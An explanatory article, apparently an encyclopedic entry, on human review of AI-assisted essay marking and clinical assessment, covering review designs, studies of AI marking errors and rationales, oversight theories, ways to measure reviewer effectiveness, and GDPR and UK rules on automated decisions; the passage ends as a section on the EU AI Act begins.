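# Human oversight of AI-assisted evaluation in education and clinical assessment

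## What is AI-assisted evaluation, and where does a person review it?

AI-assisted evaluation is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to help judge a person or their work. The judgement may be a mark for an essay, a rating of a trainee's skill, a diagnosis or the interpretation of a psychological test. The system may supply a complete draft mark with comments, or only a box around a suspicious patch on an X-ray. Schools, universities and hospitals that use such systems usually have a teacher, examiner or clinician review the output before or after it takes effect. This reviewer can override the output by changing or rejecting it.

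How much an error matters depends on what the institution does with the result. A high-stakes assessment has serious consequences for the person assessed, affecting, for example, their qualification, diagnosis or access to treatment. Educators distinguish summative assessment, which decides a grade or whether a student moves on, from formative assessment, which only guides further learning. Nguyen, Ha and Mai point out in *AI-Assisted Formative Assessment in Clinical Education* (2026) that the same AI output can be formative in a coaching conversation and summative when a school uses it to decide whether a student progresses.

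"Clinical assessment" can mean assessing patients, through diagnosis, image reading or psychological testing. It can also mean assessing clinicians in training, for example when a simulator scores a student's surgical technique or a language model plays a patient and then writes feedback on the consultation. An error can leave a patient's disease untreated, or result in a trainee passing before they are ready or being held back when they are.

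### When is an output wrong?

A reviewer can correct an error only if there is something to compare the output with, which researchers call the reference standard. For a multiple-choice question it is the answer key, but an essay has no key. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Williamson that England's exams regulator Ofqual published in January 2026, therefore distinguishes accuracy from agreement. Markers can be accurate where a single correct mark exists, but elsewhere they can only agree with someone, typically a senior examiner whose mark counts as the "definitive" one within a range of legitimate marks. If the examiner gives an essay 65 and the AI system gives it 62, they disagree, but possibly neither is wrong.

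Medicine has an advantage over essay marking because later events sometimes show whether a judgement was correct, and essays have no comparable check. Breast screening studies, for example, count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. Some of these tumours will have grown only after the X-ray, so the count is an imperfect measure of what the readers missed. The diagnosis may also come two years after the screening, too late to help the person reviewing the X-ray.

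Reliability is the consistency of a set of marks. Classical test theory treats each observed mark as a true score plus error, and defines reliability as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed marks. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in marks reflects real differences between candidates. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support how people use the marks. Marks can be reliable without being valid, as when a program gives a history essay one mark for every hundred words, which is perfectly consistent but almost worthless as a measure of historical understanding.

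Human judges are inconsistent, and the two fields handle this differently. Most organised screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, with a consensus or arbitration process when they differ, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. Exam boards in England do not consider it feasible to mark every script twice, so most disagreement between examiners goes undetected. In both fields, human disagreement limits what can be concluded from comparing AI with people. An AI system that disagrees with an examiner as often as a second examiner does is doing no worse than that colleague on that measure, though its disagreements may differ in kind. Guidelines from the testing organisation ETS, cited by Williamson, warn that two human markers differ through their individual quirks, while an AI system may differ from humans systematically, for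 instance by over-penalising spelling. A systematic difference affects the same kind of student every time, instead of averaging out across markers as individual quirks tend to.

### How a system produces a mark

Automated marking is much older than today's language models. The simplest scoring engine applies a rule, such as one point for any answer containing "oxygen" or an agreed misspelling of it. To build a feature-based engine, developers choose measurable properties of a text, such as the range of its vocabulary, and fit a statistical model to answers that people have already marked. In simple versions the mark is a weighted combination of those properties, so an expert can inspect the weights, and the same answer always receives the same mark.

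A large language model is a network with up to billions of adjustable values, trained to predict text. An institution can train it further on marked essays, or just give it the mark scheme in a written instruction, called a prompt. Language models are attractive because one system could mark every subject. This matters a lot in England, where exam boards rarely reuse questions and so have few marked answers on which to train a dedicated engine. However, even the designers cannot trace how a particular essay led to a particular mark, and the same essay may receive a different mark on another run. As a compromise, some test providers use a language model but limit its influence on the score. The Duolingo English Test, for example, breaks writing ability into components and lets a language model's rating affect only one component at a time.

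A language model given a mark scheme may not apply the criteria separately. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 small open models as they scored answers from a Taiwanese English test. For each criterion, they found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished good answers from copies deliberately made worse on that criterion alone. They then strengthened one pattern at a time. If the models applied the criteria separately, strengthening the "grammar" pattern should have raised the score of an answer with damaged grammar more than strengthening the "vocabulary" pattern did. The advantage was only about 2% of the effect. This result held even for the seven models whose scores best matched those of human raters, so good agreement with humans is not evidence that a model applies the criteria separately. The models were small and had not been trained to follow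 instructions, so commercial systems may behave differently.

A language model can also write a rationale for its mark, but this is more generated text and is not guaranteed to reflect the computation behind the mark. Reviewers may mistake it for a record of how the model reached the mark. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested a restricted form of rationale. They had nine language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on a seven-point scale and list the ten sentences that mattered most. They then deleted those sentences one by one and had the same model score the transcript again. The average change per deletion was about 0.04 of a point for the most responsive model and about 0.02 or less for the others. Increases and decreases partly cancel in that average, so scores for single lessons may have changed more. The researchers still concluded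 that such rationales are unreliable as justifications for a score.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested language models that compared pairs of text summaries. The researchers kept the summaries the same but changed their labels, which showed the true source, the wrong source or a badge that carried no information. Both the models' verdicts and their explanations shifted with the labels. Summaries differ from student essays, but this result gives reviewers reason to check a model's rationale, as well as its verdict, against the work itself, however sensible the rationale sounds.

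### One essay, from submission to result

Before an AI system marks an undergraduate essay, academics have written the mark scheme and staff have chosen the system and the prompt, all of which shape the result. The essay must then reach the system in digital form. This is trivial for coursework, but most exam candidates in England still write by hand, and Williamson notes that transcription software built on language models can "correct" a candidate's mistakes. A reviewer who looks only at the typed version will miss these changes. The system returns a mark, usually with comments, and a person can then review it at several points.

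In AI-first review, the reviewer sees the AI's output before forming a judgement. For example, a lecturer may open an essay with a mark of 62 already on the screen and either accept or change it. This can lead to anchoring, where a first number or answer influences a later judgement, and to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other evidence or to miss what the system did not flag. As Williamson observes, a lecturer who still reads every essay properly saves little or no time, so the arrangement saves much time only if the lecturer reads less thoroughly.

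In parallel judging, the lecturer marks the essay and records the mark before seeing the AI output, so the judgement is independent and not anchored to the AI's. The university then combines the two marks, or sends the essay to another marker if they differ too much. In a similar arrangement, the AI system only checks the lecturer's mark, which stands unless the gap is large. A large gap prompts a review of the essay or of the marker, who may need retraining.

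Other arrangements save far more labour because nobody reads most of the essays. A lecturer may handle only the cases that the system or a separate rule flags as difficult. This works only if the right cases are flagged, and the confidence that language models report is often a poor guide to whether they are right. It also means that some students get a human mark and others do not, in effect under slightly different criteria. In the most distant form of oversight, staff monitor statistics such as the average mark, its spread and differences between groups of students, and perhaps check a sample of scripts. They can detect that a whole cohort's marks have drifted, but will hardly ever discover that one student should have had a First. Williamson also asks whether people must re-mark everything if the sample turns up a bad mark that nobody can explain.

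When a person reviews the evaluation only after results are released, a student's appeal may be the first time anyone examines the essay closely. This is already common in conventional exam marking, where a second examiner normally sees a script only if quality control selects it or someone queries the result. Review at different stages varies in cost and in how many errors it catches, and an institution can combine stages.

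### One mammogram, from X-ray to recall

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 for breast screening every three years. Two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the decision goes to arbitration. Some centres also use arbitration whenever either reader recommends a recall. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* lists several roles AI could have in this process: as one of the two readers, as on-screen support for readers, or as triage that decides which images need human reading.

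A British study called GEMINI used AI to check decisions that human readers had already made. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, neither the two readers nor the third, who resolved their disagreements, could see the AI opinion. Two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious regions marked, only when the human readers had decided against recall and the AI output favoured it. The AI output could therefore lead to an extra recall but could not cancel one. The original decision was independent of the AI, but the second look could not sensibly have been, because its purpose was to examine what the system had found.

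In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 before radiologists read it. A radiologist still saw every image. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that images scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

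More automated designs drop the human reading for some women. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a 2023 simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues in which any examination with a score of 3 or below counted as normal without a radiologist reading it. The researchers chose that cut-off in advance to exclude about half of all examinations. Under such a rule, the only human oversight left for those women is statistical monitoring, with interval cancers as the main warning sign. The review also covers a study in which both radiologists saw the AI marks as they read. Two people still read every image in that design, but their readings are no longer fully independent because they see the same marks.

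### What a reviewer of essays has to catch

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the May 2026 report of a Cambridge-led project, gives the most detailed recent account of AI errors in university marking. Psychology students at three British universities volunteered 761 essays that human examiners had already marked under normal conditions. The team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash mark them again. All three companies have since released newer models, and the team limits its figures to the versions it tested. It tried 27 prompts per model on 153 of the essays, kept the best, and combined the three models' marks in a weighted average. The final results include those 153 essays, so they may slightly overstate how well the models performed.

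| University | Essays | Same degree class as human mark | Average gap (marks out of 100) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

British universities sort marks into five classes, from First to Fail. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports agreement on the class around half the time, a plain average across the three universities. Counting every essay equally gives about 44%, since Manchester Metropolitan supplied most of them. The researchers suspect that results differed between the universities because the range of grades did, with the narrowest range at Cambridge and the widest at Manchester Metropolitan. A narrow range makes the right class easier to hit, but it normally lowers a rank correlation,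 and Cambridge had the highest of the three. Something else probably differs as well, perhaps the type of assignment, since the Cambridge essays all came from invigilated exams and the Manchester Metropolitan essays came from coursework.

On average, every model gave several points less to an essay that a human had marked 75, and several points more to one marked 50. Human and AI marks were about equal in the upper 50s to low 60s. Part of this would happen with any second marker, because an unusually high first mark is partly luck and a second marker will tend to give a lower one. But luck cannot explain why the models' marks covered only 47% to 82% of the human spread, since a second human's marks should vary about as widely as the first's. The consequences are worst near the class boundaries. A First starts at 70, so a loss of six marks turns a 75 into an Upper Second, and a hurried reviewer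 has no reason to question a 69 because it looks ordinary.

The models also gave somewhat higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences or used a wider vocabulary. These features had almost no relation to the human marks, so a polished but thin essay is a likely candidate for an inflated mark, and its fluency may well make the inflation harder to notice.

Running the system again will not expose these errors. When OpRaise had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. A second model is not much of a safeguard either, because the models agreed with one another far more closely than with the human examiners. All three models chose the same class for only 56% of essays, so their disagreements can flag some doubtful cases, but where they share a bias they will agree on the wrong mark.

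## What makes a review active rather than symbolic, and how can one tell?

Most institutions rely on a person to find the errors that an AI system makes, but they may gain nothing by appointing one. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives the example of a system that sorts students' requests for support, ranks their urgency and drafts replies. A member of staff sees a summary of each case and can approve, edit or refer it. If the summary omits the detail that makes a message urgent, and dozens more are waiting, the staff member will probably approve it, and the workflow diagram will still show a human decision.

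A symbolic review is formally in place but has little or no effect on how many errors reach students or patients. In an active review, a competent person examines the evidence, can change the result and does change it when it is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is a sensible test, but an institution also needs to know in advance what a reviewer must have to pass it.

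### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. "Causal power" is the ability to change the system or its effects. "Epistemic access" is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what might go wrong and what would prevent it. "Self-control" is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which someone too tired or bored to concentrate may lack. "Fitting intentions" means wanting to reduce the risk, as the person's role requires. On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An examiner who knows that a mark is wrong and could easily correct it, but doesn't care, is morally responsible for the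 mark but isn't overseeing the system effectively.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions because a competent person knows what to do and can do it, which the other conditions already cover. They treat time pressure as something that undermines knowledge and, in extreme cases, power. A head of department can't mandate epistemic access but can allocate hours and assign specialists, so for practical purposes it helps to list six conditions: evidence, understanding of the system's limits, power to change the result, time, competence and motive.

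Suppose a university teacher is approving AI marks for history exams, and a clinician is signing AI-drafted reports on head scans. In each of the following cases, they lack only one thing they need.

A teacher approves too high a mark for written accuracy because she sees only a typed transcript, in which software has corrected the student's spelling, and not the handwritten script. A clinician sees today's scan, on which the AI system has marked a small bleed, but not a scan from two years ago that shows the same bright spot in the same place. The spot is a harmless calcium deposit, and the patient is kept overnight for observation unnecessarily. Even when reviewers have access to such evidence, they may not use it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether information is available, whether the reviewer notices it and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly. For example, an old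 scan that opens only in a different program is available but easy to overlook.

Reviewers who have all the evidence may still not know where to look most closely. A model may tend to mark the best essays too low, as OpRaise's did. A teacher who doesn't know this may think an essay marked 69 deserves 72 but let the mark stand because examiners often differ by three marks. Similarly, if the scanning tool often misses thin bleeds close to the skull, a clinician who knows this will check there whenever the tool finds nothing, while one who doesn't will give that area the same quick look as the rest of the scan.

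Some reviewers can spot an error but have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference. For example, a teacher might be able to enter a corrected mark after the records system has sent the AI mark to the board that awards degrees, but the board never looks at later changes. A clinician might be free to rewrite the whole report, but only an hour after the emergency team acted on the AI system's provisional result.

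Time is easier to check because it can be calculated. A marker who reviews ninety exam essays in an hour has 40 seconds for each, enough to read the AI's comments but not the essay. A clinician with a long queue of reports may examine the highlighted regions and skip the rest of each scan, where any bleed the tool missed will be. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) unusually includes time in its definition of meaningful control, alongside knowledge, information and authority. It also cites a World Health Organization warning that adding AI to overburdened clinics will not produce meaningful oversight unless workloads or infrastructure also change.

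More time won't help a reviewer who lacks the relevant expertise. A specialist in medieval trade, covering a colleague's course on modern China, may read a fluent essay twice without noticing that the writer has confused two land reforms. An emergency doctor who seldom interprets head scans may study a faint bleed at length and still accept the tool's negative result.

Finally, a capable reviewer may have good reasons not to object. The University of Kent post points out that a process encourages approval if approving takes one click while rejecting takes several steps or a written justification. For the clinician, an override might mean ordering another scan and missing a waiting-time target they are responsible for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes the principle that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput.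 Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but that if only overrides require a report, a reviewer who can't put a doubt into words may keep quiet about it.

In each of these cases, the review fails even though five of the six conditions hold, and strengthening one condition does not make up for the absence of another. A university that scores its review process five out of six could therefore have a process that catches almost nothing.

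### Control without a reviewer at every decision

The conditions so far concern the reviewer, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look at the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" over these weapons but had no detailed account of what it was. They argue that a person in the loop isn't enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence what matters. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

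Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if they did. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background did not meet this requirement. It gave good results on its pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A marking system that rewards length has a similar defect. It may give a long, well-argued essay the right mark, but it would have given much the same mark if the student had padded out a poor argument. A lecturer who compares only a few good essays with their marks won't discover this.

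Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In the paper's example, nobody meets this condition because programmers know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a hospital, the condition would be unmet, even with a qualified person signing every report, if the supplier knew that a tool misses thin bleeds but assumed clinicians would answer for the reports, and the clinicians accepted that responsibility without knowing about the missed bleeds.

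On this view, control doesn't require someone to approve each result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that if self-driving cars are unsafe around cyclists, society could keep control of them by putting cars and cyclists in separate lanes. By the same reasoning, a university that lets AI mark only short factual answers, after testing it on such answers, might have more control than one that lets it mark everything and asks lecturers to click "approve". Sterz and colleagues, by contrast, start with the case of a person supervising the system, though they apply their conditions to other roles as well.

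The two accounts also treat bad intentions differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. Sterz and colleagues say that a racist official who overrides an admissions system to keep out applicants of colour is not overseeing it effectively, because the official's intentions don't fit the role. An institution that wants to protect the people it assesses needs Sterz and colleagues' stricter standard, because a prejudiced examiner can have control of a system and still treat them unfairly.

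### Green's objection: people may not be able to do it

Both accounts describe what good oversight would be. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) asks whether people can provide it and concludes that they mostly can't. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggested that a reviewer should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm.

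Green argues that the evidence is against all of these remedies. Judges in several American jurisdictions could already override risk scores, and often did so to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. In experiments, people who departed from algorithmic advice usually did so in the wrong cases. Explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust it more when it was wrong. People also continued to rely too much on automation after training and explicit instructions to check.

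He adds a more general reason for doubt. An institution usually adopts an algorithm because it outperforms the staff in some respect, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. This objection is strongest where the AI is better than its reviewer, and weaker in essay marking, because the models OpRaise tested often disagreed with human examiners.

Green's second objection would hold even if reviewers became good at their job. Promising human review reassures people about systems they might otherwise reject, and it shifts responsibility from those who chose the system to those who operate it. He cites a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that it would have been the same without the score. But a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to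 use one that isn't allowed to change any. A school has the same problem if it defends AI marks as "only advisory" while relying on them to save its teachers' time.

Green's evidence conflicts with Sterz and colleagues' account less than it first appears. Their conditions define success, so a reviewer who meets them in full knows which result is wrong and acts on it. Green presents evidence that permission to override, explanations and warnings often fail to produce that knowledge. Both can be right, and the open question is how often real workplaces meet the conditions. Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, and he mentions an exception: child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His general claim is therefore better read as a presumption than as a universal rule.

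Sterz and colleagues look for ways to improve the system, the reviewer's training and the working conditions, whereas Green puts the burden of proof on the institution. Before a public body adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it, through experiments first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The body should also publish its case for democratic approval and keep monitoring afterwards. Without that evidence, it should not use the algorithm for that decision, even with a reviewer.

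### Measuring what a review achieves

To meet that burden of proof, an institution has to measure how well its reviewers perform. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists and that staff attended a course. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, someone has to establish which AI outputs were wrong, using a reference standard such as blind marking by senior examiners or the patient's later diagnosis.

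The two most important measures are then the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. The number of errors after review equals the number before it, minus those the reviewer corrected, plus those the reviewer introduced.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and every change to a wrong result corrects it. Reviewer A changes nothing. Reviewer B changes 100 results at random, and so changes 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. Reviewer C also changes 100, of which 60 were wrong and 40 right.

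| Reviewer | Override rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 180 |
| C | 10% | 60% | 4.4% | 80 |

B and C have the same override rate, yet B nearly doubles the number of errors while C reduces it by a fifth. An institution that reports only how often its staff override the AI can't distinguish B from C. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. If an employer set a minimum override rate on that basis, B would meet it as easily as C, and A could meet it by changing results at random.

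C's result may look disappointing for someone who catches 60% of errors. Correct results outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so review reduces the total number of errors only if the catch rate is more than nine times the false override rate. C's is 13.5 times as high. If the developer improves the system so that only 20 results in 1,000 are wrong, and C's two rates stay the same, C will correct 12 errors and spoil about 44 correct results. That leaves about 52 errors, where the AI alone made 20. In practice C might learn to trust the better system and intervene less. But review that reduces errors in a mediocre system can add them to a good one, even when the standard of review is the same, so an institution needs to measure again after a major update.

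*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. The theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and their general readiness to object. The usual measure of that ability, d′, is z(catch rate) − z(false override rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Reviewer B scores 0, as anyone choosing at random would on average, and C scores about 1.95. Training that only makes reviewers more suspicious raises both rates without changing d′.

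A high d′ isn't enough, though. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models acted as the overseers, illustrates its terms with an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations. Its d′ is about 2.1, slightly better than C's, but if every rejection reversed the result, it would turn the 100 errors in the example into 523. The study also counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects a wrong output and names the criterion it violated. Human reviewers' reasons are worth recording in the same way, because B's ten catches were luck and a record of reasons would probably show it.

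The simple count treats all errors as equal and every change as either right or wrong. This works tolerably for pass-or-fail decisions. With marks out of 100, a reviewer may replace one wrong mark with another, so the institution has to decide beforehand how far a mark must be from the correct one to count as an error, and should record whether the change brought it closer. In medicine, errors also differ in severity. If C's 60 corrections caught missed bleeds and the 40 spoiled results led to unnecessary repeat scans, the drop from 100 errors to 80 greatly understates the benefit.

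Review time, the time a reviewer spends on each result, is better at exposing symbolic review than at proving active review. If an essay takes ten minutes to read and the median approval takes 40 seconds, most of the essays went unread. A median of 15 minutes could mean careful reading or an idle browser window. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking review time together with correction rates, the reasons for corrections and staff training, and also reading individual cases, because a high correction rate doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight.

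### Compared with what?

Judging what a review achieved requires comparing the final results with what would have happened without it. Part of this is easy if the institution keeps the original AI outputs. In the example, they would show that C reduced 100 errors to 80. But without a reviewer, the institution might never have adopted the AI system and might have left the work to people instead. If those people would have made only 70 errors, students are worse off with the AI system, even with C reviewing its outputs. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding form of effective oversight "synergy", in which people and AI together do better than either alone. In this case, C would meet their less demanding standard of error detection but would not achieve synergy.

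To find out how reviewers would have done alone, an institution needs some cases that they judge without the AI. It can assign these at random, or ask reviewers to record an independent judgement before they see the output. The second option also shows how each reviewer responds to disagreement with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) measures how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right and their own first answer was wrong, and how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI is wrong. Neither measure is available when reviewers see the AI's output first, because there is no independent answer to compare. Both also miss cases in which the person and the AI begin with the same wrong answer, as a table in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) shows. This could be a serious gap in essay marking if fluent writing raises the lecturer's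 marks as much as the model's.

Suppose, finally, that a university's teachers change only one AI mark in 200. A critic calls this rubber-stamping, and the university replies that the AI is simply good. The override rate can't settle the argument, because it depends on three unknown quantities:

override rate = (catch rate × AI error rate) + (false override rate × share of AI results that are correct)

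A reviewer who catches every error can have the same override rate as one who catches only 5% of them. If neither overrides a correct result, both rates are 0.5% when the first reviews a system that is wrong once in 200 results and the second reviews a system that is wrong once in 10.

The marks that the teachers approved still need an independent check. The university can have examiners re-mark a random sample of them without seeing the AI mark or the teacher's decision. A sample of 100 of reviewer A's approvals would contain about ten errors, and the chance of it containing none is below 1 in 30,000. A sample of that size with no errors would rule out a system as bad as the one in the example, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The examiners should also re-mark a sample of the overridden results to estimate how many of the changes were mistakes.

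If the AI is very accurate, it will make too few real errors to show whether the teachers would catch one. The university can then plant results it knows are wrong, count how many the teachers correct, and remove the rest before release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* already recommends using known-wrong cases to train reviewers, and the same cases could be used to test them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and teachers who expect a test may concentrate harder than usual, so the test probably overestimates how many real errors they would catch. If they still approve most of the planted errors, the university should not count their review as a safeguard. The AI's results may be fine for now, but the teachers would be unlikely to notice if an update or a new type of exam question made them worse.

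## What do laws and regulators require of the reviewer?

Under data protection law, human review can mean that the special rules for automated decisions don't apply. A university may have to follow those rules if it releases AI marks unread, but not if its lecturers properly consider every mark. Other laws require human review, and an institution that omits it breaks the law however accurate its AI system is.

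The first role gives institutions a reason to describe an automated process as a human one, so regulators and courts have had to decide when a person's involvement is real. The second role raises the questions of who may review and what they must be able to do.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR covers exams as well as medical records, because the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data.

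Under the article's three exceptions, an institution may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. An institution can use health data for such decisions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

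Article 22 of the GDPR restricts certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Token human involvement, such as a click to approve, does not take a decision outside the article, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

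In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied an automatically calculated score predicting whether that person would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also worried that loan applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

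The court's reasoning could also apply in education. If a company scores applicants' essays and universities reject almost everyone who scores below 60, the company's score could be the automated decision, even if an admissions officer signs every rejection. But the court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. How often officers follow the score can't establish this, for the same reason that an override rate can't, so a court would have to examine how the officers reached their decisions.

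The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has published some of the most specific guidance on what reviewers must do. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the AP argued in a March 2025 consultation draft that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. This comes close to requiring an active review. The final guidance, published on 23 July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A clinician would therefore have to look at a patient's older head scans even if the AI system had analysed only today's.

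Guidance of this kind does not bind courts, and a recent fine against Uber does little to test it. The AP, the Dutch data protection authority, fined the company €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French authority that received the drivers' complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The AP would have had to decide how much review is enough if a hurried employee had approved every deactivation.

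### The UK test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The requirement that human involvement be meaningful, which had appeared only in guidance, is now in the statute.

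The consequences of failing the test have also changed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). An institution may now usually automate a significant decision if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions that use health data or other "special category" data remain restricted.

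The ICO published draft guidance on the test on 31 March 2026. For involvement to be meaningful, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
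- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply this list, which is not exhaustive, to every decision about a person. The institution should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

These criteria rule out several of the arrangements that save the most labour. The ICO says spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. If university staff read 5% of essays and release the AI marks for the rest, 95% of the marks are solely automated. Review must also come before the decision takes effect, so a solely automated mark keeps that status even if someone reads the essay carefully on appeal. Academics' work in writing the mark scheme does not change the status either, because the ICO does not count designing or building a system as involvement in a later decision.

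The ICO has compared its test with what reviewers do in recruitment. Most employers it contacted believed that their managers made the hiring decisions and that the AI scores only supported them, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button for each one.

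On this reasoning, two students in the same exam could receive legally different kinds of decision. If a lecturer carefully reads the essays that the AI system has placed near a class boundary and approves the others without checking them, only the first group's results have had meaningful human involvement. In the case study, the employer's training records and approval button were not enough, because the manager had not looked at the candidates' answers. A regulator might therefore look for evidence that the reviewer examined the work itself.

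The guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and ICO (2026) promised to use the responses in a final version. That version had apparently not appeared by 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions among the regulator's next steps. Even the final version would be the regulator's interpretation of Article 22A, and a court could disagree with it. British courts may also consider the SCHUFA ruling, but they don't have to follow it.

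### Oversight as a duty under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. It divides responsibility for that oversight between the developer and the deployer, the institution that uses the system.

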